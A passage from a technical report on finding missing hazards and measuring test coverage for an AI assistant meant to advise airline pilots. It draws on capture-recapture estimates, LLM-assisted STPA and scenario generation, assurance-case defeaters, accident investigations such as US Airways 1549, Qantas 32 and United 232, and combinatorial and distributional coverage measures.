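The developer sees only the 40, 35 and 28, and again calculates that three events are missing. In fact 13 are missing, and 12 of those are the unfamiliar kind that the developer most needs to find. Adding ten more events that neither panel could have imagined would not change the lists or the estimate. When the panels have similar training, the developer should treat the estimate as a minimum.

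The estimate can also be too high. If one panel consists of pilots and the other of software engineers, each may concentrate on its own field, and the small overlap between their lists will make it seem that many events are missing. Their combined list would probably still be better than one from two panels of pilots. A developer who wants to find more events should therefore choose people with different backgrounds, even though the estimate will be harder to interpret.

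Someone also has to decide which entries match. One panel might write "engine failure" and the other "loss of thrust", which can have other causes. In the defence project, a different auditor did the matching each time. The estimated total fell from 67.5 hazards at the midpoint to 46.9 at the end, when the contractors had listed 46 between them. Caseley and colleagues think the lists had probably matured. But the contractors used similar methods, and both drew on checklists and experience of comparable projects, so the final estimate of about one missing hazard may be too low.

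### Language models as additional analysts

A language model can draw up another list with little effort. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that uses language models for parts of the analysis. The paper reports high accuracy in tests on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. Such tools may save time, but completing a step in someone else's analysis is easier than finding a hazard that person overlooked.

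The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared STPA analyses of three hardware systems by models from five vendors and found that their thoroughness varied more than threefold. The researchers also had a Claude model analyse the hazard-analysis system itself. It identified 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions, each with a link to a hazard and a corresponding safety constraint. The software creates those links automatically, so the complete set of links is not evidence that the 15 hazards were the right ones. The model marked none of the 156 possible actions as inapplicable, which suggests that a person would still need to pick out the plausible ones.

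Neither result shows whether a language model finds dangers that a competent human team would miss. To test that, researchers could give both the same unfamiliar system and compare their lists with what later went wrong. Models also learn from many of the manuals and accident reports that people in aviation read, so a model and a panel of pilots may overlook the same events. A developer who treated them as independent panels in a capture-recapture estimate could easily underestimate how many events both had missed.

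### Judging which combinations matter

Unlike a program that simply generates combinations of events, experts can select which ones to test. Testing all 1,225 pairs from a list of fifty events would take about 1,840 hours. If experienced pilots could narrow these to 61 pairs, or about 5%, testing would take about 92 hours.

Pilots can make this selection because they know how one problem leads to another. Ice can block an airspeed probe and disrupt the airflow over the wing, so a blocked probe and disrupted airflow should be tested together. Smoke may force a crew to switch off electrical equipment they would otherwise use on the approach. A failed cabin light hardly matters in the cruise, but it does if passengers have to evacuate at night. Someone without that knowledge might give all these pairs the same priority, or discard the last one because a cabin light seems trivial.

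Some of this knowledge is hard to find in a manual. Alves and colleagues give the example of a steady loss of airspeed, which can mean ice is forming on the wings. The amount of loss that should prompt action depends on the aircraft, and a pilot who knows the type is likely to recognise the problem sooner than a novice.

Selection is risky because discarded pairs are not tested. A developer could have two groups select pairs separately and test any pair that either group keeps. In the example, if each group kept 61 pairs and they agreed on 40, the developer would have 82 pairs to test. This would take about 123 hours, still far less than testing all 1,225 pairs.

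### A shared assumption about pilots: the Boeing 737 MAX

Experts can foresee an event and still misjudge how crews will respond. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a sensor. The software relied on that sensor alone to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

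Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to a 2019 US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety assessment, Boeing classed this failure as "major" in normal flight. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, follow a procedure they already knew.

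Boeing checked these assumptions in a simulator by moving the horizontal tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On a real flight, that reading could also trigger a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about unreliable speed and height. The accident crews faced several warnings at once, and the NTSB found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

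The engineers had listed the event, but they tested a simpler scenario than the one the crews encountered. An assistant's developer could make the same mistake by testing engine failure with one clear alert and an attentive pilot. After a real failure, the crew might also have smoke, several alarms and a controller calling on the radio, and might misread advice that seemed clear in the test.

More experts might not have prevented the mistake, because people at Boeing had already seen warning signs. The final report of the US House transportation committee, published in 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Despite both warnings, Boeing still held its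 assumptions when the aircraft entered service.

### Recording a missing event in an assurance case

Such objections have a formal place in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an assistant, the main claim might be that its advice is safe enough for airline flights. Two smaller claims could support it: that the event list contains everything that matters, and that the advice is sound for each event listed. Test results can support the second claim but have no bearing on the first.

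A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one of these claims. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a drone, where the claim that the battery has enough charge for the flight may fail if the battery monitor is badly calibrated. For the assistant's first claim, the defeater is "unless an event is missing from the list". For the 737 MAX, the engineer's question could have become "unless the single sensor fails", and Boeing would have had to record an answer.

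People who build a safety argument tend to look for support for it. To make the search for objections more systematic, Gohar and colleagues collected defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety argument) from ten papers and sorted them into seven categories, including faulty reasoning, changes in operating conditions and weak evidence. Reviewers can use the categories as prompts, but Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme based on published cases may reinforce known patterns and overlook new risks.

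Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, propose that developers explain how they identified their assumptions about a system's surroundings and why they think the set is complete. A conventional standard may require certain methods for finding those assumptions without stating why the result should be trusted. For an event list, a developer could report who was on each panel, how much their training had in common, how far their lists overlapped and what STPA added. The developer could also check the list against scenarios drawn from incident reports. If a new group with a different background found no additional events, that would support the claim that the list is complete more than the same result from the original panel.

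This evidence can weaken the defeater but not remove it. Alves and colleagues want safety arguments to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can imagine new information that would overturn them. They accept that this may be impossible in an unpredictable environment, and suggest adding a catch-all claim to acknowledge unknown defeaters. No evidence can support such a claim, so the argument has what they call an "ugly and visible incompleteness". They prefer this to hiding the gap, but would rather developers improved the system until no unknowns remain.

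Another response is to limit the harm when an event is missing from the scenarios. A conventional autopilot disconnects in situations beyond its certified abilities and leaves the pilots to cope. Alves and colleagues argue that a system replacing one of the pilots must "never give up", because the remaining pilot might be fighting a fire in the cockpit. They give two accidents as examples. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, and such a system could have offered to hold pitch and thrust steady. On United flight 232 in 1989, the aircraft lost all its hydraulic systems and the crew controlled it by varying engine thrust, which an adaptive controller might also be able to do.

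Nobody could certify either response as safe, so Alves and colleagues would relax the certification requirements for such situations. They warn that developers might use the exception to avoid demonstrating safety in difficult cases that they could have tested properly, and that a system might enter its emergency mode when it didn't need to. To prevent unnecessary activation, they propose an independent monitor that compares the flight with a model of safe flying. The monitor could raise an alarm without identifying which event had caused the problem, but the developer would have to show that the model was complete.

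An assistant that only advises two pilots can leave the flying to them. It could still provide useful facts, such as the distance to nearby airports, while warning the crew that nobody had tested its advice for their situation. This would answer part of the defeater if the assistant could recognise that the event was unfamiliar.

Even a well-supported argument may not stay valid. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that traditional safety cases assume engineers have analysed all the hazards and that the system will stay largely the same until the next planned change. An assistant built on another company's language model may change when that company updates the model. Its advice could then become worse even for events it handled well in tests, so the developer would have to add a second defeater, "unless the model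 has changed since the tests".

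## Accident and incident records: events that procedures did not cover

After an accident, investigators work out what the crew faced and compare it with the guidance the crew had. This can reveal an event that no expert had listed, but only after it has happened in flight. In three well-documented airline emergencies, the crews had checklists for part of what happened and had to improvise the rest.

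### US Airways 1549: both engines lost at 3,000 feet

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board took off from LaGuardia airport in New York and flew into a flock of Canada geese. Each engine took in at least two birds of about eight pounds, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The aircraft climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. About three and a half minutes after the collision, the captain landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

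The handbook had a checklist for the failure of both engines, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Airbus reasoned that a double failure would most likely happen at high altitude, where airliners spend most of their time, and did not consider a version for low altitude. US Airways' pilot training also simulated the failure at high altitude (25,000 feet), and at least one engine always restarted.

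The three-page checklist required the crew to try restarting the engines first, with 30-second pauses, and gave the steps for landing on water only in its third part. That order makes sense at high altitude, because an A320 without thrust can glide about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. That is 50 miles from 20,000 feet, but less than 8 miles from 3,060 feet.

On flight 1549, the crew completed most of the first part of the checklist and never reached the rest. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to recover. He could not have known this, because no airliner engine at the time had sensors that could identify the type of damage. The captain immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity, although this step came much later in the checklist. Starting it early preserved the aircraft's main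 electrical supply and its automatic protection against stalling.

Guidance for this event in this phase of flight would have put the auxiliary power unit step near the top and moved quickly to a landing place and a target speed. A longer checklist could also include a "gate", such as an instruction to skip to the landing steps below 3,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude, and asked the FAA to require manufacturers to produce one. Four years later, the handbooks in Burian's study still had no shortcut to the landing steps.

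Investigators had pilots try to return to an airport in a simulator. Pilots who turned back immediately landed safely in eight of 15 usable runs. In another run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the problem and decide what to do. That pilot did not reach the runway. A developer who relied on the first 15 runs might have built an assistant that recommended returning to LaGuardia.

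Airbus had already changed the checklist once because of accident reports. Crews had found it hard to jump between procedures, so in 2005 the company moved the steps for landing on water into the checklist for a double engine failure. The revised checklist was longer and did not tell pilots to turn off the ground-proximity alerts, as the separate water-landing checklist did. On flight 1549, those alerts suppressed a low-speed warning while the captain was flying more slowly than he intended. The crew did not get far enough through the checklist for the omission to matter, but a slower descent might have exposed it.

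### Qantas 32: many failures from one cause

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of an Airbus A380's four engines about four minutes after the aircraft left Singapore with 469 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) that fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The aircraft lost some hydraulic and electrical power, braking and flight controls, and fuel leaked from the wing.

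The A380's monitoring system displays each fault with the steps for handling it, so the designers had foreseen many of these failures individually. Other accounts put the number of warnings at more than 50, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response*. Regulators had also foreseen that a disc might burst and published a model of the likely damage, but the actual damage went beyond that model. One fragment cut wires in the wing, and another cut wires under the fuselage that backed up some of them.

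The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near Singapore and worked through the procedures for about 50 minutes. Five pilots were in the cockpit, two more than usual for the flight, because of a training check. One of them went into the cabin to look at the wing. The crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they no longer trusted the fuel system. The ATSB thought the usual crew would probably have responded in much the same way, though they might have needed longer or dropped less important tasks.

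When the pilots entered nine failures and the maximum landing weight into the landing-distance software, it returned "no result" because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. For each failure, the software multiplied the distance by a factor that included a safety margin, so it applied the margin nine times. If the margin were 10% (an invented figure), this alone would multiply the distance by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4.

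The crew then entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes above the maximum for landing. Above that limit the software applied the margin only once, so it gave a shorter distance for a heavier aircraft. It predicted that they would stop with 100 metres to spare, and they stopped with about 150. Airbus later calculated that full braking would have left 1,700 metres. Tests with one or two failures at a time could easily have missed the software flaw.

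In an event like this, the crew needed advice on what had probably caused the failures as a group, which systems still worked, and which standard steps had become risky. An assistant that only looked up a checklist for each message would have added little to what the aircraft already displayed, and might have encouraged the crew to move fuel towards a leak.

Fifty events form about 2.5 billion sets of nine, but the failures on Qantas 32 shared a cause. An engineer could start with a fragment leaving the engine at a certain angle, find the wires and pipes in its path, and determine what would fail. With a good model of the fragments, this would produce far fewer and more realistic cases.

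### United 232: no procedure for losing all hydraulics

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a fan disc in its tail engine broke apart. While the crew were running the engine shutdown checklist, the flight engineer saw that all three hydraulic systems had lost pressure. The pilots could no longer move the control surfaces.

Engineers had kept the aircraft's three hydraulic systems physically separate so that a single failure would not disable them all, and crews trained for the loss of two. But according to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the manufacturer (Douglas), the FAA and the airline had considered the loss of all three "so remote" that nobody needed a procedure for it.

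The crew found they could influence the aircraft with the two remaining engines. An off-duty training pilot among the passengers came forward and operated the throttles, one in each hand. The aircraft rose and sank about once a minute, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. After 44 minutes they reached a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but the right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

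A checklist probably would not have saved the others. The NTSB had DC-10 pilots fly a simulation of the damaged aircraft. They could control its speed, direction or rate of descent separately, but rarely all at once, and the investigators concluded that pilots could not be trained to land it safely. The study produced some advice, which Douglas sent to airlines. Had that advice existed in 1989, an assistant could have given it to the crew. The crew radioed United's maintenance staff but got no useful guidance, and an assistant trained on the same manuals might have done no better.

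Douglas instead changed the aircraft, adding a valve that closes if one of the hydraulic systems starts to lose fluid. This cuts off the damaged pipes in the tail and preserves some control. The FAA made the change compulsory. When a developer finds an event for which no advice would be good enough, the aircraft's manufacturer may have to deal with it.

Records could have cast doubt on "so remote" well before 1989. In 1981, a fan assembly broke out of the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011 and disabled three of its four hydraulic systems. In 1985, a Boeing 747 in Japan lost all four of its hydraulic systems after a faulty repair gave way. Its crew also tried to steer with the engines, but the aircraft crashed and more than 500 people died. The NTSB's review covered 203 cases between 1976 and 1983 in which parts broke out of an engine, and about one in eight caused significant or severe damage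 to the aircraft.

In 1970, when large engines of this kind were new, Douglas assured the FAA that an engine failure was extremely unlikely to affect other systems. That estimate may have seemed reasonable then. But the NTSB found no central, up-to-date collection of such failures, and without one it was harder to notice that the estimate needed revising.

### Four kinds of gap

The table groups the gaps by what designers or procedure writers missed, and lists ways an assistant's developer might look for similar gaps.

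| Gap | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Known event in the wrong phase | US Airways 1549: both engines fail in the climb | Try each event in every phase |
| Several known events at once | Qantas 32: one burst disc damages many systems | Trace everything that a single cause could damage |
| Event judged too unlikely | United 232: all hydraulics fail | Record the reason and review it after each relevant accident |
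| Unknown event | None of the three, from the crew's point of view | Compare the list with outside records, and plan for surprises |

Some events fit more than one row of the table. Flight 1549 would also fit the third row, because Airbus wrote its checklist for high altitude, thinking a double engine failure was unlikely lower down. The table also doesn't cover every weakness. On the 737 MAX, Boeing had listed the failure but misjudged how pilots would respond. On Swissair flight 111 in 1998, the crew had a checklist for smoke, but it would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the fire.

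Records can also contain earlier cases of an event that is unknown to the people dealing with it. After Qantas 32 landed, the crew could not shut down one of the undamaged engines. It ran for about three hours beside leaking fuel until firefighters stopped it with foam. The airport's emergency service had no procedure for this, but the ATSB found four earlier cases, the first in 1982.

Of the events in these accidents, the failure inside the Qantas engine came closest to being unknown. After the disc separated from its shaft, the engine did not behave as Rolls-Royce had expected, and the disc sped up until it burst. But the crew mostly saw faults that already had names and procedures.

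### Incident reports as raw material

Major accidents are too rare to supply many scenarios. Pilots report far more incidents that ended safely, many of them to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and others in aviation. Each record has a written account and categories such as the weather, flight phase, aircraft parts involved, human factors and outcome.

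A developer can turn a report into a test by giving an assistant the same event, phase of flight and conditions, and then changing one of them. For example, the developer might move a flap problem from approach to just after take-off, add a sick passenger, or shorten the runway. The original version is also useful if the event isn't on the developer's list of scenarios.

The categories make reports easier to search, but they can mislead. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample record that lists the phase as "climb" and the failed parts as a flight control computer and navigation equipment. The accompanying account describes a warning about the wing slats while the crew were preparing to land. Whether the mistake is in the database or the paper, a developer who used only the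 categories would test a different event from the one the crew faced.

### How HaGen generates scenarios

Mascia and colleagues built HaGen, a tool that uses a language model to write new hazard scenarios in the style of ASRS reports. The analyst chooses an outcome, such as damage to the aircraft, and can add conditions, such as an airline flight on final approach in clear weather. The model must then fill in a fixed set of fields with permitted values and write an account that fits them.

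HaGen links each scenario to the most similar real reports in a set not used for generation. An analyst can therefore check whether something similar has happened, but the links do not identify the source of the scenario.

Each scenario also has a plausibility score. The software takes every possible group of the scenario's causes and checks whether that group has occurred with the chosen outcome in at least one past report. For a scenario with *p* causes, the score is

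Σ (groups of *k* causes with a precedent ÷ all possible groups of *k* causes), for *k* = 1 to *p*

Suppose the outcome is a diversion and the causes are icing and a failed navigation unit. If past reports include diversions with each cause but none with both, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. If a report describes a diversion with both causes, the score is 2/2 + 1/1 = 2, the maximum for two causes. The paper presents a second formula as equivalent, but that formula gives 2/3 in the first case. The score does not estimate probability, because one precedent counts as much as a thousand.

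The study used 9,964 ASRS reports, with 1,993 held out for testing. It tested three small language models, each with and without extra training on ASRS reports, and with either no examples or three examples in the prompt. Each of these 12 versions generated 200 scenarios, 20 for each of ten outcomes.

A scenario counted as invalid if it broke the required format, used a value that was not allowed or had the wrong outcome. The measure of realism was the Jaccard distance between a scenario's categories and those of the closest real report in the test set. This distance is 0 if all the values match and 1 if none do. The table gives the results for models without extra training.

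| Model | Examples in the prompt | Invalid scenarios | Distance from closest real report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 4% | 0.80 |
| Llama | Three | 13% | 0.54 |
| Ministral | None | 47% | 0.81 |
| Ministral | Three | 23% | 0.75 |
| Phi | None | 39% | 0.75 |
| Phi | Three | 43% | 0.61 |

Extra training mostly made the results worse, and when the prompt had no examples, it raised the share of invalid scenarios to 86–98%. The researchers chose Llama with three examples as the best version. Its categories were about as realistic as those from older methods that produce no written account, and all of them did better than random selection.

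In a second version, HaGen+, a separate search program first chooses a combination of causes with a high plausibility score, and the language model writes only the account. This eliminated the invalid scenarios and reduced the standard deviation of the accounts' realism scores from 0.12 to 0.02. All three language models date from 2024, so a current one would probably make fewer formatting errors even without the search program.

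The realism test has a more basic weakness, which better models would not fix. It gives higher scores to scenarios that resemble past reports, so a copy of an old incident would score very well, while a credible new danger might score badly. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts rate the scenarios, which the study did not do. A "valid" scenario may also make no sense, since the format check could pass one that lists "taxi" as its phase but describes events at 30,000 feet.

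The researchers intend HaGen to suggest candidates for qualified analysts, who would review each one before using it and would also have to supply the right advice for it. An ASRS record may include what the crew did, such as diverting to another airport, but a safe landing does not prove that diverting was the best choice.

### Events that never reach the records

Mascia and colleagues warn that ASRS favours hazards that people noticed and survived, and under-represents catastrophes. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also depends on who chooses to write one. If pilots at one airline report every misheard radio call and those at another report none, a developer might wrongly conclude that only the first airline has a problem.

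Incident records are especially likely to miss problems that crews resolve uneventfully. If a crew notice an odd combination of faults, find no checklist for it, solve the problem in two minutes and land on time, they may see nothing worth reporting. Yet a developer could learn from a report that the handbook had a gap and how a competent crew dealt with it. An assistant tested only on reported incidents might do badly in situations that pilots routinely handle without help.

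New designs have little history, and older records may be a poor guide to them. FAA guidance from 1988 assumed that a burst disc would break into three pieces, only one of which would go through the aircraft. After United 232, the NTSB found that this did not match the actual damage and asked the FAA to revise the guidance. Regulators continued to draw on in-service experience, but 21 years after that accident, the damage to the Qantas A380 again exceeded their model.

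### Whether old reports can yield a new kind of event

Mascia and colleagues use "novel" to mean a plausible combination that nobody has listed before, "rather than a previously-unknown failure mode". The three accidents suggest how extreme such combinations could be.

Recombining old reports could easily have produced flight 1549 by moving the failure of both engines, which was already in the handbook, to the initial climb. Qantas 32 would have been harder to produce this way. If each of nine failures had occurred before, and so had every pair of them, but no three had occurred together, the scenario would score 2 out of a possible 9. A program that selects for high scores would probably discard it.

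To anticipate the United 232 accident, an analyst would have needed to know how the aircraft was built. The 1981 accident had disabled three of another aircraft's four hydraulic systems, and the DC-10 had only three. The pipes ran differently in the two aircraft, so this did not prove that a DC-10 could lose all three systems, but it was a good reason to check. HaGen's categories include the aircraft model but not the layout of its pipes. A language model might contain some information about the layout from its training, but using it would not raise the plausibility score.

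Recombining the categories cannot add a value that isn't already among them. An assistant might fail in ways that no pilot has had reason to report, for example by switching to the procedure for a different version of the aircraft halfway through an emergency. The language model could still generate such a failure in its written account, but the analyst would have no similar report to compare it with.

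## Measuring how much of a defined domain has been tested

After a developer defines a domain from expert judgement, records or both, software can measure how much of it the tests have covered. The developer divides each parameter into bins, such as 1,000-foot bands of height, and forms every combination of one bin per parameter. Coverage is the share of those combinations that contain at least one test.

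Three parameters with ten bins each give 1,000 combinations, and ten such parameters give ten billion. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), tests for a self-driving car should cover at least all the essential scenarios in the original design. Developers can reduce the number of combinations by considering only a few parameters at a time or by removing combinations that cannot matter.

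### Counting a few parameters at a time

In t-way coverage, the developer takes the parameters in groups of t and counts the combinations of values within each group. Pairwise coverage, which EASA asks for, is the case where t is 2. The table uses four tests from *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, with invented flight conditions in place of the original letters.

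| Test | Engine failed | Smoke | Night | Low height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four parameters form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of yes and no, which makes 24. The tests cover 19 of them, or 79%. The five missing combinations are engine failure with smoke, engine failure at night, engine failure at a safe height, smoke by day, and night without smoke.

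A stricter measure counts a pair of parameters only if the tests include all four of its combinations. Two of the six pairs (33%) qualify. For groups of three parameters, the tests include 15 of the 32 possible combinations (47%), but no group has all of its combinations tested (0%). A developer could therefore report 79%, 47%, 33% or 0% coverage for the same four tests.

A set of tests with high coverage can still miss important cases. Suppose a developer tests a normal flight and then each of 50 events on its own, for 51 tests in total. Kuhn and colleagues show that this approach always covers 75% of the pairwise combinations when every parameter is a yes or a no. The missing 25% are the 1,225 combinations in which two events happen together. However, Kuhn and colleagues also cite an experiment with 128 faults planted in five programs, where tests of this kind found as many faults as pairwise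 tests did, so coverage is a loose guide to how many faults a set of tests will find.

Engineers can also cover many combinations without aiming to. Kuhn and colleagues measured the coverage of more than 7,000 tests that other engineers had written, using their own judgement, for spacecraft software with 82 parameters. For 82% of the pairs of parameters, the tests included every combination of values. All 82 parameters together had about 2 × 10²⁵ possible combinations, so no set of tests could have covered more than a tiny fraction of them.

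Pairwise tests missed a combination of three conditions in the earlier ditching example, and real software has similar faults. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed 15 years of medical-device recalls and found a fault that involved four conditions: a dose given on demand, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes this case and cites other studies in which pairwise tests could have found between 50% and 97% of software faults. It also reports that in NIST's work across several fields, combinations of at most four to six conditions could trigger every failure.

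That limit may not apply to a neural network. In conventional software, a programmer writes rules such as "if A and B, then C", and few rules mention more than six conditions. A network combines all its inputs in every calculation, so there is no obvious reason its errors should depend on only a few. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used images of handwritten digits to show that combinatorial coverage can help select demanding tests for a learned model. That supports using the measure to choose tests, but does not establish how large t has to be.

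Efficient sets of tests also suit emergencies poorly. Slides published by NASA (2012) describe 13 tests that contain all 960 three-way combinations of ten yes-or-no parameters. The set can be this small because each test combines many values. One test sets four parameters to "yes", so if the parameters were failures, an assistant would face four at once. It might then correctly advise "land immediately" even if it had misunderstood three of them.

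### Counting every combination for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues at DLR set a stricter rule than pairwise coverage. They wanted tests to reach every combination of values across all the parameters, except combinations that developers could show to be impossible or harmless. They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its state has five variables.

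| Parameter | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's height relative to the pilot's own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Intruder's rate of climb or descent | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 |

Together they form 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

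The method begins by grouping related parameters. For example, a developer could merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, after checking that this does not hide a dangerous difference. VerticalCAS has so few parameters that the researchers skipped this step.

The developer then does a dependency analysis to work out how the parameters limit one another. Some limits follow from physics, such as how far an aircraft can climb in ten seconds. Others are statistical, such as how often icing occurs at a given height, and the developer has to estimate them from data. Physical limits can prove that a combination is impossible, but statistical limits can only show that it is rare, so the developer would need the authority's permission to leave out a rare combination.

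The developer then turns these limits into constraints that remove combinations, and divides what is left into bins. Parameters that matter more for safety should have finer bins. Stefani and colleagues used equal bins throughout for simplicity, with height bins of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Finally, software calculates

coverage = combinations reached ÷ combinations remaining

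and the developer adds tests until the result is 1.

The largest reduction came from using a single bin for each of two variables. The intruder always flew level in the simulations, so its vertical rate needed only one bin. The researchers also put all nine kinds of previous advice into one bin, because that variable exists to stop the advice from switching back and forth and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations, a cut of 99.7%.

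Two constraints reduced the number further. One removes encounters in which the intruder is too far above or below to become a danger in the time left. The greatest height difference that still matters is

h_max = min(1,500 feet, 100 feet + closing rate × time)

The 100 feet is the vertical separation below which the researchers count an encounter as a near collision. The closing rate is the maximum climb or descent rate of the pilot's aircraft, 3,200 feet per minute or about 53 feet per second. With ten seconds left, h_max is about 633 feet, so tests can ignore an intruder flying level 1,000 feet above. With about 26 seconds or more left, h_max reaches 1,500 feet and the limit rules nothing out.

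The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. This halves the number of combinations to 96,000, and the height limit then removes another 19,584, leaving 76,416.

The researchers compared this set with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the original 192,000 combinations (3.36%), but only 2,001 of the 76,416 that met the constraints (2.62%). The constraints therefore removed more than two-thirds of the combinations that the simulations had reached. The low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage. The comparison also produced a list of the 74,415 missing combinations, which developers can turn into new simulated encounters.

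### Whether the reduction removes dangerous encounters

Stefani and colleagues say their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but for the height limit this is true only while the intruder flies level. Suppose an intruder is 1,000 feet above with ten seconds left and descends at 3,200 feet per minute while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate. The gap shrinks by about 1,067 feet, so the aircraft could collide, but the 633-foot limit excludes this encounter. The paper's remedy is to add the two aircraft's maximum rates. The developer would then also have to restore the 32 bins for the intruder's vertical rate, increasing the number of combinations from 192,000 to more than six million.

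The rule about diverging encounters also works only if the intruder is flying level. If the pilot's aircraft descends at 500 feet per minute and an intruder 300 feet above it descends at 2,000, they reach the same altitude in 12 seconds. The rule would still classify the encounter as diverging, because it uses only the vertical rate of the pilot's aircraft.

This rule can fail even with a level intruder. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, with ten seconds left. The aircraft are separating so slowly that they will be only about 67 feet apart vertically when they are closest, which is within the paper's threshold for a near collision.

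The software itself could also create the danger. If two aircraft are separating safely and the system wrongly tells the pilots to climb, it could bring them back together. The height limit allows for this kind of manoeuvre because it assumes the worst vertical rate the aircraft can reach, but the rule about diverging encounters assumes that the aircraft will stay on its current path. Dropping that rule and keeping the height limit would leave 152,832 of the 192,000 combinations, a reduction of 20% instead of 60%.

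Ignoring the previous advice is questionable for a similar reason. A system that has just told the pilots to climb may need to respond differently from one that has given no advice, because a reversal takes time to carry out. If both situations share a single bin, one test with no previous advice would count as covering both.

These problems would be easy to correct in a system this small, and the researchers present their study as a proof of concept. With more parameters, it is harder to notice that a constraint has removed a dangerous case. Each constraint therefore needs its own check, such as running a random sample of the combinations it excludes to see whether any end in a near collision.

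### Whether the tests resemble real flights

A developer also needs to know how often the assistant will be right in ordinary use, which requires representative tests. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a way to measure how representative the tests are for each parameter. The developer first needs a target for the share of operation that should fall into each bin. Real flight data are the best source for this target, followed by a trusted simulation, a physical assumption, and finally experts or existing standards.

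The main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the target with the test data:

D = Σ P × log(P ÷ Q)

P is a bin's share of the target, Q is its share of the data, and the sum runs over all the bins. If all the shares match, D is 0. The researchers call a value below 0.05 "excellent" and a value of 0.5 or more a "fail". EASA sets no thresholds, so these are only suggestions.

Suppose an airline's flights are at low, medium and high altitude for 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, but the tests are split 10%, 30% and 60%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

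0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.139 + 0 − 0.091 = 0.047

This counts as excellent, although the tests spend half as much time as they should at low altitude, where a crew has the least time to correct bad advice.

Rare events hardly affect the divergence. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers treat the bin as if it held one millionth of the data. If an engine failure just after take-off has a target share of one in a million and the tests contain none, its contribution is close to zero. Testers can therefore use the divergence to detect that they have neglected a common condition, but not that they have missed a rare emergency.

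The chi-squared test, which EASA recommends, adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. If the total, χ², is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the developer concludes that the data don't match the target. With a large data set, even a trivial difference can lead to this conclusion. For example, if the target is split 50–50 and the data are split 51–49, χ² is 0.4 for 1,000 rows, well below the usual limit of 3.84, but 400 for a million rows.

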